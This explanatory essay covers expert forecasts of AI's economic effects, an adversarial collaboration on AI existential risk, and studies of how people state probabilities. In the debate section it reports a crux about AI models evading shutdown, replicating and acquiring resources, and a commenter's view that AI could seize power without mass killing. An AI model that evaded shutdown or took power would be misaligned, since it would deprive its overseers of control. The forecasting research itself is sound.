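Economists are used to being asked for ranges. For growth, employment and a few other measures, the institute asked for the 10%, 50% and 90% points of each respondent's forecast. The 10% and 90% points mark the 80% interval. For growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress, the economists' median answers were 1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0%. The typical economist expected modestly faster growth but gave a one-in-ten chance to growth of 7% a year or more.

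A forecaster's single prediction leaves out their uncertainty, and it can also differ from the centre of their own probability distribution. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, used a long-running US survey that asks the same forecasters for both a single prediction and a probability distribution. Most of the single predictions of growth and inflation were close to the centre of the forecaster's distribution. Those that differed tended to be more optimistic about the economy. For instance, a forecaster might predict 3% growth while their own probabilities centred on 2.5%.

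Two economists with identical beliefs can also report different numbers if a survey doesn't define "best guess", because one may give the median and the other the mean. An economist whose three answers were 1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0% has a median of 3.5%. The mean is higher because the upper answer is further from the median than the lower one. A common rule of thumb, which weights the three answers 30%, 40% and 30%, puts the mean at 3.8%. The institute removed this ambiguity by asking explicitly for the 50% point, but the answers could still be too optimistic.

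The range also depends on how the institute combines the economists' answers. Its main results take the median of everyone's 10% figures, then the median of the 50% figures, and so on. For growth to 2030 with no condition attached, this gives a range of 1.0% to 4.0%. Fitting a probability curve to each economist's answers and averaging the curves gives 0.7% to 4.6%. The second range is wider because it includes the economists' disagreement with one another, so studying that disagreement requires the averaged curves. The first range is closer to what a typical economist believes.

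### Splitting the variance

The monthly panel's researchers divided the variance of its forecasts into each expert's own uncertainty and disagreement between experts. The economics study divides each of those again, into a part about which scenario will happen and a part about what will happen within a scenario. For this purpose, the institute merged slow and moderate progress into one scenario, leaving rapid progress as the only other.

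The study explains the method with two imaginary forecasters of growth in 2030.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0%, standard deviation 0.9 | 2.0%, standard deviation 0.6 |
| B | 10% | 6.0%, standard deviation 0.9 | 2.4%, standard deviation 0.6 |

Begin by pooling the two. Together they give rapid progress a 25% chance. A gives it four times the probability that B does, so A's view makes up four-fifths of the pooled forecast for that scenario, and the pooled mean is $0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 6 = 7.6$. The same reasoning gives A two-fifths of the weight in the other scenario, where the mean is $0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 2.4 = 2.24$. The variance that comes from not knowing which scenario will happen is

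$$0.25 \times 0.75 \times (7.6 - 2.24)^2 \approx 5.39$$

Next comes the uncertainty that each forecaster would still have if they knew the scenario, which is the average of their squared standard deviations:

$$0.25 \times 0.9^2 + 0.75 \times 0.6^2 \approx 0.47$$

The forecasters also disagree about growth within each scenario, by two points if progress is rapid and by 0.4 points otherwise:

$$0.25 \times (0.8 \times 0.2 \times 2^2) + 0.75 \times (0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.4^2) \approx 0.19$$

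The total is 6.05. The difference between scenarios accounts for 89% of it, and what happens within them for the other 11%.

It would be easy to conclude that 89% of the variance is disagreement about AI, but most of it isn't disagreement at all. Even if B left the room, A would still be unsure whether rapid progress was coming. If $p_i$ is forecaster $i$'s probability of rapid progress and $d$ is the gap between the two pooled means, the between-scenario variance is

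$$d^2 \times \text{average of } p_i(1-p_i) \; + \; d^2 \times \text{variance of } p_i$$

The first term, each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen, is 4.74, or 78% of the total. The second term, their disagreement over the odds (40% versus 10%), is 0.65, or 11%.

The institute applied the same arithmetic to its real respondents. The last column below shows the AI experts' forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, the case where forecasters disagreed most.

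| Source of variance | A and B | Economists, growth to 2030 | AI experts, participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 61.7% |
| Own uncertainty over which scenario comes | 78.4% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Disagreement over which scenario comes | 10.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Most of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Even an economist who knew how far AI would progress by 2030 would be very unsure about growth, because recessions, wars and policy are unpredictable. Disagreement between economists makes up about a sixth of the variance, and almost all of it is about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario.

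Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post by the economist Tyler Cowen, quotes a summary that wrongly attributes the 5.2% of variance between scenarios to disagreement about AI capabilities. Of those 5.2 points, 4.9 come from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur. Disagreement about capabilities, as the study measures it, accounts for 0.3% of the variance. The misreading weakens the study's argument by making this disagreement look 17 times larger than the institute found.

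AI experts disagree far more about employment in 2050. Their own uncertainty accounts for about a third of the variance, and disagreement within scenarios accounts for more than 60%. Economists disagree less, with disagreement within scenarios accounting for 39.7% of their variance. Forecasts based on different theories of the economy diverge more over longer horizons.

### Why the odds matter so little

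Economists disagree about how far AI will progress. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. These differences hardly affect their growth forecasts because they expect rapid progress to add little to growth by 2030.

The size of the effect can be checked roughly from the published figures. Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average. Their median growth forecast was 3.3% if it happens and 2.5% with no condition. Treating those medians as averages, growth without rapid progress must be

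$$\frac{2.5 - 0.14 \times 3.3}{0.86} \approx 2.4$$

and the gap between the scenarios is about 0.9 points. The variance between scenarios is then $0.14 \times 0.86 \times 0.93^2 \approx 0.10$, out of a total of 2.23, or about 5%, which matches the study's result.

The gap is so small that disagreement about AI progress could not have explained a large share of the variance in growth forecasts. If half the economists had been certain that rapid progress was coming and the other half certain that it was not, their disagreement would have accounted for about 7% of the variance by the same rough method. The split is therefore good evidence that the surveyed economists think growth by 2030 depends only weakly on AI progress, but it is not evidence that they agree about AI progress.

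Merging slow and moderate progress also hides the question that most divided the economists, which was how likely slow progress is. A quarter of them gave it a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The study counts any effect of this disagreement on growth forecasts as disagreement within a scenario, as though it were about economics. However, the economists' median growth forecasts under slow and moderate progress were only 0.6 percentage points apart, so counting it as disagreement about AI progress would reclassify perhaps 1% or 2% of the variance. That is several times the reported 0.3%, but most of the disagreement would still be within scenarios, as the institute found.

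The fitting introduces its own errors. The institute asked for ranges only under rapid progress and with no condition, and inferred everyone's range for the merged scenario from those two. Some people's answers were inconsistent. For example, someone who gives rapid progress a good chance and expects it to change growth a lot cannot also have a very narrow overall range, and the calculation returns a negative variance for that person. The institute removed these cases, which made up about a quarter of the AI experts' participation forecasts for 2050. If the inconsistent answers came mostly from people with unusual views, the remaining sample understates disagreement.

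### The February 2026 panel

From 9 February to 2 March 2026, the institute gave a shortened version of the survey to its monthly panel, which included 54 economists and 51 computer scientists. The panel's economists expected faster AI progress than those in the main study. Their median probability of rapid progress was 20%, compared with 10%, and their probability of slow progress was 25%, compared with about 40%.

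The main study had been collecting answers since October, so the panel's economists had seen more recent models. They were also different people, recruited from a different list. Either could explain the difference, but the economists' growth forecast for 2030 was still 2.5%. With a 0.9-point gap in growth, adding ten points to the probability of rapid progress raises expected growth by less than 0.1 percentage points, which would disappear in rounding.

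Comparing economists with computer scientists is a better test of what the professions disagree about. The computer scientists gave rapid progress a 15% chance, slightly less than the panel's economists did. But their median forecast for annual growth to 2030 if rapid progress happened was 5.0%, compared with the economists' 3.0%. Three-quarters of the economists gave 4.8% or less. The computer scientists also differed more among themselves, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 3.5% to 9.3%. With about fifty people in each group, the exact gap between the medians is uncertain, but it is probably too large to be due to chance.

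The computer scientists were less confident than the economists of rapid AI progress, and the two groups also differed on what would follow from it. This suggests that the professions don't disagree mainly about AI. Either the computer scientists have a different theory of how the economy absorbs new technology, or they imagined a more powerful technology when they read the same description.

A later wave of the panel, from June and July 2026, covered advanced economies as a whole. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects 5% growth in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and gives a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Most of the panel's experts are not economists, so these forecasts are a poor guide to what economists think.

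### Cunningham's argument

Estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The economist Tom Cunningham tabulated such forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), including an extra 1.5 percentage points a year from Goldman Sachs's economists and 2.8 from another group of economists. He concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

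In his view, forecasters mostly agree about AI's current effect on the economy, how fast firms adopt new tools and how well AI's output can replace people's, but they forecast different growth rates because they disagree about how capable AI will be. The most extreme forecasts fit this description fairly well. Daron Acemoglu, one of the best-known sceptics, calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, based on the tasks it could realistically take over in the near term. Anton Korinek has modelled an economy in which AI can do nearly all work and productivity could grow by more than 18% a year. Because the two estimates assume different AI capabilities, Acemoglu could accept Korinek's model without changing his own forecast. The institute accepts that such disagreements can be partly reconciled.

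Cunningham and the institute reach opposite conclusions partly because they compare different people. He compared authors who each chose an AI to write about, while the institute gave everyone the same descriptions and asked what would follow. Few of the institute's respondents held extreme views, and it capped growth forecasts at 10% when calculating their variance, although some AI experts had forecast well above that. A sample with more people who expect explosive growth would have produced a different split of the variance.

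In the formula for A and B, disagreement over the odds of rapid progress counts in proportion to $d^2$, where $d$ is the gap between growth under rapid progress and growth otherwise. A and B think rapid progress would transform the economy, with a gap of 5.4 points, and most of their disagreement is about whether it will come. The surveyed economists have a gap of about 0.9 points, and almost none of their disagreement is about whether rapid progress will come. Cunningham's description therefore fits the surveyed economists badly. It suits a debate among people at AI companies, because two people who both think advanced AI would multiply growth will argue about when it arrives. It also misses a dispute between someone whose gap is 0.9 and someone whose gap is 5.4, who disagree about how much rapid progress would affect the economy.

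The survey's design may partly explain the economists' small gap. Respondents saw past data for each measure, as on the monthly panel, and the institute suggests that they may have stayed too close to it. That would make their answers for the different scenarios more alike, which would shrink $d$ and make disagreement about AI look unimportant.

### One scenario, different worlds

Splitting economists' disagreement into a part about AI and a part about economics works only if forecasters who seem to agree about AI have the same AI in mind. Suppose two economists each give rapid progress a 14% chance, but one imagines systems that just meet the description and the other imagines far more capable systems that have begun to automate scientific research. Suppose also that both would expect 3% growth in the milder case and 10% in the extreme one, so one enters 3% and the other 10%. The calculation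 would count this as a large disagreement about economics, although they disagree only about what AI would be like in that scenario.

Respondents could imagine different kinds of AI under the same scenario. Each scenario combines research, programming, creative work and robotics, and the institute told respondents to choose the best overall match even if progress was uneven. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit. The institute checked respondents' written reasons for differences in interpretation and found that people who departed from the description usually did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. It concludes that the ambiguity had a limited effect. The reasons are decent evidence that respondents didn't imagine wildly different mixtures of abilities, but weaker evidence about how far beyond the description they imagined AI progressing,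 because few people would think to mention it.

The problem is worse for forecasts of 2050, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two people can agree that progress will be slow until then but expect completely different technology twenty years later, and the split will count this as disagreement within a scenario. This may explain much of the AI experts' disagreement about employment. Disagreement within scenarios accounted for 61.7% of the variance, and 51.6 of those percentage points arose under slow or moderate progress, where the descriptions give the least information about what AI will be able to do by mid-century. Some of those experts may have expected AI to stay a useful assistant, and others may have expected it to replace most workers in the 2040s. Cunningham would call that a disagreement about AI, but the survey data can't distinguish it from a disagreement about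 the labour market.

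## A structured debate between concerned and sceptical forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave 22 people who disagreed about AI risk eight weeks to ask each other what they meant, which survey respondents cannot do. The project followed the 2022 tournament, where months of argument had barely changed anyone's forecast and critics had blamed the quality of the debate. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, usually with a moderator, to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used it to test whether the two sides really disagreed or had misunderstood each other.

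### Two groups with opposite views

The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all taken part in the tournament and had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Their written reasons had also impressed the organisers or other participants. For the concerned group, the institute wanted people likely to put the risk above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and recruited 11 AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who know the field. Several of them also had strong forecasting records. The institute therefore chose the two groups mainly for their opinions, and they differ only loosely by profession.

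Everyone forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The study's definition covers both extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million.

The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive for humanity, and questioned AI risk specialists in three group sessions. Both sides argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Because the sceptics had the extra reading and the sessions with specialists, the project was a more thorough test of whether the case for danger persuades sceptics than of whether the sceptics' case persuades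 concerned forecasters.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The concerned group's median forecast was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the debate explains little of this. Three of the six cited the reaction of governments and the public to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released just before the project began. One of these three halved a forecast of 60% partly for that reason. Of the other three, one had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans appeared, one now thought it more likely that AI would take power without destroying humanity, and one gave no reason.

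### Restating the other side's case

During the calls, participants summarised each other's views, and at the end each listed the three best arguments for each side. The concerned participants' version of the sceptical case closely matched the sceptics' own. Both said that extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics also correctly reported the concerned group's beliefs that progress is fast, that past frequencies are a poor guide to something so new, that nobody knows how to make advanced AI share human aims, and that competition makes developers careless.

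Alex Lawsen, who had commented on a draft of the study, noted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary that the concerned participants' first argument, that survival requires many things to go right, was missing from the sceptics' account of their views. This omission may matter a good deal. A concerned participant whom the study calls Teshi explained that sceptics tend to multiply together the chances of each step towards extinction, while concerned people multiply the chances of each step towards survival. If there are five steps, each with an even chance, the sceptics' method makes extinction about 3% likely and the other method makes it about 97% likely. Two people could agree about how hard each step is and still give very different probabilities of extinction, depending on which outcome they treat as the default.

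Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding is not the main reason for the gap. The summaries support this conclusion, although the research team judged their accuracy itself. A stricter test would have mixed the summaries with statements by real members of each side and asked other members to pick out the imitations. The team also never asked participants whether the other side had understood them, and some said unprompted that it had not.

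### How to measure a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, nearer-term questions whose answers would change their long-run forecasts. For each question, a participant gave the probability $c$ that the answer would be yes, and their probability $p_{\text{yes}}$ of existential catastrophe if it was. The researchers calculated the forecast for a "no" from these and the participant's overall forecast $p$:

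$$p_{\text{no}} = \frac{p - c\,p_{\text{yes}}}{1-c}$$

A consistent forecaster cannot expect to move in a particular direction. If they already thought the evidence would probably raise their forecast overall, they should have raised it today. They can still expect to move some distance one way or the other, and the value of information measures how much. The study's examples fit the standard formula

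$$\text{value of information} = H(p) - \left[c\,H(p_{\text{yes}}) + (1-c)\,H(p_{\text{no}})\right]$$

where $H(p) = -p\log_{10} p - (1-p)\log_{10}(1-p)$ measures uncertainty. It is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Someone who learned for certain whether AI would cause the catastrophe would have no uncertainty left, so the largest possible value of information is $H(p)$. The study reports most results as a percentage of that maximum. Because the scale is logarithmic, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than a move from 15% to 18%.

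The strongest crux is whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar body will conclude that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade attempts to switch them off. Among the pairs of forecasters, this question had its median effect on Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the concerned side.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
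| Chance of the finding by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast if testers report the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

For Yael, the question has 1.35% of the maximum value of information. For Blake, it has practically none.

The value of discrimination measures how much closer two people should expect to be once they know the answer. The pair disagree about how likely the finding is, so the researchers pool the two probabilities with the geometric mean of odds, which gives 22.17%. The expected gap is then

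$$0.2217 \times 30.3 + 0.7783 \times 19.2 \approx 21.7$$

or one percentage point less than today. Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly larger reduction, 1.22 points or 5.35% of the gap, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. They ask how much each person would gain, in logarithmic score, by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right. Adding the two gains gives

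$$D(a,b) = (a-b)\left[\log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{b}{1-b}\right]$$

for forecasts $a$ and $b$, which is the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log odds. A crux scores well if $D$ falls on average, and badly if it rises.

If testers report the finding, the gap between Blake and Yael grows to 30 points, because Yael becomes more worried and Blake's forecast hardly changes. The gap is still expected to narrow on average, because the more likely outcome is that 2030 arrives without the finding and Yael becomes slightly less worried. Weighted by Yael's own odds, Yael's two possible forecasts average 22.9%, which is where Yael started. The expected gap shrinks in percentage points only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely, which lowers the pooled probability of the finding.

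### Which questions would change minds

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes. The organisers asked everyone to spend about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. The table gives the median value of information in each group, as a share of the maximum, and the median effect on the gap across the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. All the questions except the last have a 2030 deadline.

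| Event | Concerned | Sceptics | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
| Two major powers formally at war for a year | 2.04% | 0% | 2.11% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| US economy grows by an average of 4% a year | 0% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0% | −10.33% |
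| World output rises 15% above its previous record within a year, by 2070 | 8.93% | 0.02% | −5.34% |

The question about AI testing was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting its ten-minute and hour-long versions together. No other question was best for more than seven. Resolving the AI testing question would close only about a twentieth of the typical pair's gap. Each participant's most informative question did somewhat better, providing a median of 5.3% of the maximum possible information for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics.

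Many events that people argue about would not change their forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the data and code behind the study, gives the example of Eve, a sceptic with a 3% forecast. Eve saw a 15% chance that AI would be behind most of the costliest cyberattacks and that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least 100 people. Her forecast would be 3% whether or not this happened, so the question's value is zero.

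The cruxes' small effect is partly due to arithmetic. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to ever raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The cruxes also cover only the first seven of the 77 years to 2100. And the researchers did not ask how forecasts would change if several cruxes came true together, which might move people much more than any single one.

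For both groups, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of the five safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of important new evidence. If so, each side doubts the quality of evidence that would convince the other side's experts.

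Participants disagreed most clearly about what it would mean for world output to grow by 15% in a year. Ten of the 22 would take it as a sign of more danger, eight as a sign of less, and four as neither. Both the concerned and the sceptical groups were divided. Some thought such growth would show how powerful AI had become, and others thought it would mean people must have learned to control it. Such growth would therefore not settle the argument about risk, although the two groups disagreed strongly about how likely it is. The median concerned participant gave it a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%.

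On one question, the sceptics expected more of AI than the concerned participants did. It asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list, or one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. The two groups would still disagree widely about existential catastrophe whichever way the question resolved. The median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it did not, while the median concerned participant's was 20% if it did and 23.75% if it did not.

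Such conditional forecasts may be a poor guide to how people would really react. One crux concerned two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. The median concerned participant's risk estimate given these disasters was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the hour-long version. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also said that particular new policies would hardly change their forecasts, but some then lowered them because governments had begun to pay attention.

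Participants may also have read the same crux differently. Lawsen suggested that when asked about an AI that resists being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI will think of one defying powerful governments, while a sceptic will think of something harmless that technically meets the criteria. Their conditional forecasts would then differ even if they would react identically to any actual event. The same problem arises when economists imagine different AI under one scenario, and here it apparently remained after eight weeks of discussion.

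### A wider definition and a longer deadline

The two groups agreed much more closely on other questions about the far future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider list of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average wellbeing below 4 on a ten-point scale.

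| Event caused by AI | Deadline | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe (final forecasts) | 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 | 167 |
| More than 60% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 |
| Any outcome on the wider list | 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 | 4.6 |
| Any outcome on the wider list | 3023 | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

Widening the definition cuts the ratio enormously, from 167 to under five, but the gap in percentage points grows, because the concerned forecasts rise too. The gap shrinks on both measures only when the deadline moves from 2100 to 3023. For the concerned, the date matters little, since 35 of their 40 points fall before 2100. The sceptics have only about a quarter of theirs there. They gave a median of 12% for the following century and 20% for the eight centuries after that. (The sceptics' three figures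 add up to nearly 40% and not 30% because each is a separate median.)

A sceptic's 0.12% is therefore a claim that AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity this completely and this soon. A newspaper reader could easily take it to mean that AI is safe, and many of the sceptics would object to that reading. One of them, called James in the study, said his view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Another said the group regarded a 1% risk as high.

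The thousand-year figures need caution, because most evidence on people's forecasting skill covers periods of two years or less. A sceptic who gives 30% may mean little more than that something will probably go badly wrong in a thousand years and AI is as likely a cause as any. The figure could be just as habitual an answer as 5% is for a researcher asked about extinction. The agreement shows that sceptics think disaster is possible, but it hardly shows that the two groups share a theory of how it would happen.

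The two groups may also have disagreed about AI's abilities, although their forecasts were nearly identical. Sceptics expected the last few per cent of tasks to keep needing people, and thought robots would lag behind. Their median probability that people would develop AI with these abilities but not use it widely by 2100 was about 20%, compared with 4% among the concerned. The median concerned participant said AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said this would never happen.

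Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to these definitions in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*. He thinks AI systems that seized power would probably leave some humans alive and the economy growing fast. A takeover that killed billions would then not count as an existential catastrophe, because more than a million people would survive and output would never collapse. He estimated that the study's definition covers only about a quarter of the catastrophes he expects from an AI takeover. Someone who shared this view and put the probability of a takeover at 40% would answer 10%, and a reader would think they were far less worried than they are.

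Josh Rosenberg, the study's first author, replied that the team had wanted a definition closer to Toby Ord's, which includes the loss of humanity's long-term potential. They could not find a satisfactory resolution criterion for it, and their advisers on the concerned side thought that extinction and collapse covered enough. He also pointed out that a large gap between the groups remained on the question about 60% of humanity dying. That answers Greenblatt's point about takeovers with many survivors, but neither question counts his cases in which AI gains power without mass killing, by earning it in the economy or by forming a partnership with a powerful country. Greenblatt also asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people chose to follow AI advisers who served them well. Rosenberg accepted that the question includes such good outcomes, so the 405-year gap between the two groups'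 dates reflects a disagreement about power and not necessarily about harm.

### What two extreme groups can show

No other study of AI risk forecasts has tested so directly whether misunderstanding explains the disagreement. Participants shared one detailed definition, had weeks to ask what it meant, and had to present their opponents' case. A gap of 20% to 0.12% remained, which is strong evidence that people can understand each other reasonably well and still disagree about AI. It is weaker evidence about the gap between typical AI researchers and typical superforecasters, because the institute recruited people who disagreed strongly and left out everyone in between, such as an expert near the tournament's median of 3%. People with moderate views may hold them less firmly, and more of their differences may come from wording.

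Each side had 11 people, so one or two different recruits could also have changed the medians and the ranking of cruxes. The researchers found that, after allowing for chance, most cruxes were not reliably better than others.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields often end without a clear change of mind either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of participants, found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars had often run studies together and could look at the results, whereas the AI forecasters relied mostly on old arguments and have to wait until 2030 for most of their cruxes to be resolved.

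Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the two groups think differently about the future in general, with the concerned putting more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps and the sceptics distrusting them. David Mathers, another commenter, replied that nobody knows yet whether the concerned reason this way about other subjects. If they reason this way only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Researchers could find out by running the same exercise on an unrelated dispute.

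Commenters also disagreed about how to interpret the sceptics' resistance. One superforecaster, who had worked on the 2022 tournament but not on this project, argued that if careful people with good records spend many hours on a complicated argument and remain unconvinced, the argument is probably not very strong. A participant objected that the institute had picked these superforecasters because they disagreed. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics thought their resistance was still informative, since further study could have revealed flaws in their early thinking and raised their forecasts by a few points. Both replies are fair. Repeating the exercise with randomly chosen superforecasters, the same reading and the same calls would show how much the selection mattered.

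## Experiments on how people state and read probabilities

The participants in the structured debate spent weeks making sure they were forecasting the same event. Even with a shared definition, forecasters have to express how likely they think the event is as a number or a word, which readers then have to interpret. Researchers have tested how people do both, mostly with questions about weather, climate and national security.

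### Percentages and odds

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates about the same risks. They answered in percentages, and their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the domain experts. Karger told Rodriguez in an interview that he first thought he could have just asked random people on the internet.

His team then surveyed the same sample again in a different format. Respondents saw about ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

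| Event by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X", with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The first median fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. With a world population of eight billion, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

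The team changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The examples probably accounted for much of the effect, because people can write tiny numbers as percentages. For example, the public's median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. To separate the two effects, researchers could randomly assign people to answer in percentages or odds, and show half of each group examples of rare events and the other half examples of everyday ones.

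In a later version, Karger's team removed the rarest examples, and several respondents gave the lowest probability still on the list. Karger notes that they may have had no feel for small numbers, or may have been trying to say that the risk was very low. Either way, their answers depended on which examples the researchers had picked.

The odds format did not necessarily produce better estimates. The tournament's experts and superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions, at about 1 in 25,000. The public's estimate for all causes together, 1 in 15 million, is 600 times lower. If the tournament's figure is roughly right, the public's answers in the odds format are far too low, whatever the risk from AI.

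Examples can also raise an estimate. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. But there is no record for AI like the one for deaths from stings.

People can also describe the same percentage in very different words. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI in an interview and said she would lean towards a lower risk, then put the chance at about 15%. By comparison, the concerned group in the structured debate had a median of 20%.

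The institute has since looked for better ways to ask people for small probabilities. Karger described a larger experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, on questions with known answers, such as how many people die from various accidents. In the first few hundred forecasts, some formats seemed to produce more accurate answers than others, though he warned that the result might not hold up. A reader commenting on *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a page about this work, suggested giving more weight to forecasters who handle small probabilities well. Researchers could try that on the 2022 data if they first tested the participants on questions with known answers.

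### Fifty per cent and other round numbers

Some people write 50% when they have no idea how likely an event is. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that many use the number this way, to mean "fifty-fifty" in its everyday sense. A few such answers can distort the average for an unlikely event. Suppose nine out of ten respondents give an average of 5% for extinction, and the tenth writes 50% because they don't know. The mean is then 9.5%, nearly double what it would be without the tenth person.

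Explaining the probability scale in a questionnaire may prevent careless answers of 50%. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the US public about whether AI could have experiences, told respondents that 50% means an event is equally likely to happen or not. It explained every answer between 0% and 50% only as meaning that the event is more likely not to happen, which doesn't help someone choose between 5% and 0.005%.

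Rounding also makes answers hard to interpret. In 2010 the economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari proposed using all of a person's survey answers to work out how coarsely that person rounds, then treating each answer as a range. If someone always answers in multiples of five, their 5% could stand for anything from 2.5% to 7.5%. Their 0% could stand for anything below 2.5%, a range that includes both of the superforecasters' estimates for extinction from AI, 0.38% by 2100 and one in a million by 2030. Researchers could apply the method to AI Impacts' data, since most respondents gave several percentages.

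People with a lot of forecasting practice also round their probabilities. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) studied the forecasting tournament in which researchers first identified superforecasters. They found that 49% of the forecasts were multiples of ten and another 25% were multiples of five. About a quarter were more precise, and 19% of all forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%.

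### What forecasters lose by rounding

Friedman and colleagues tested whether rounding a forecast loses information, using 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. Some intelligence professionals believe that a forecast of 63% contains no more information than "likely". One widely used textbook contains the question of what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance except stronger conviction.

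They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into steps, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its step, and measured how much this worsened the Brier score. A two-step scale corresponds to phrases such as "we judge", which mean only that something is more likely than not. A three-step scale corresponds to low, medium and high confidence, and a seven-step scale to the terms on the official US scales. The table gives the percentage by which the Brier score worsened.

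| Scale | All forecasters, mean | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI's seven terms | 0.7% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal steps | 1.9% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
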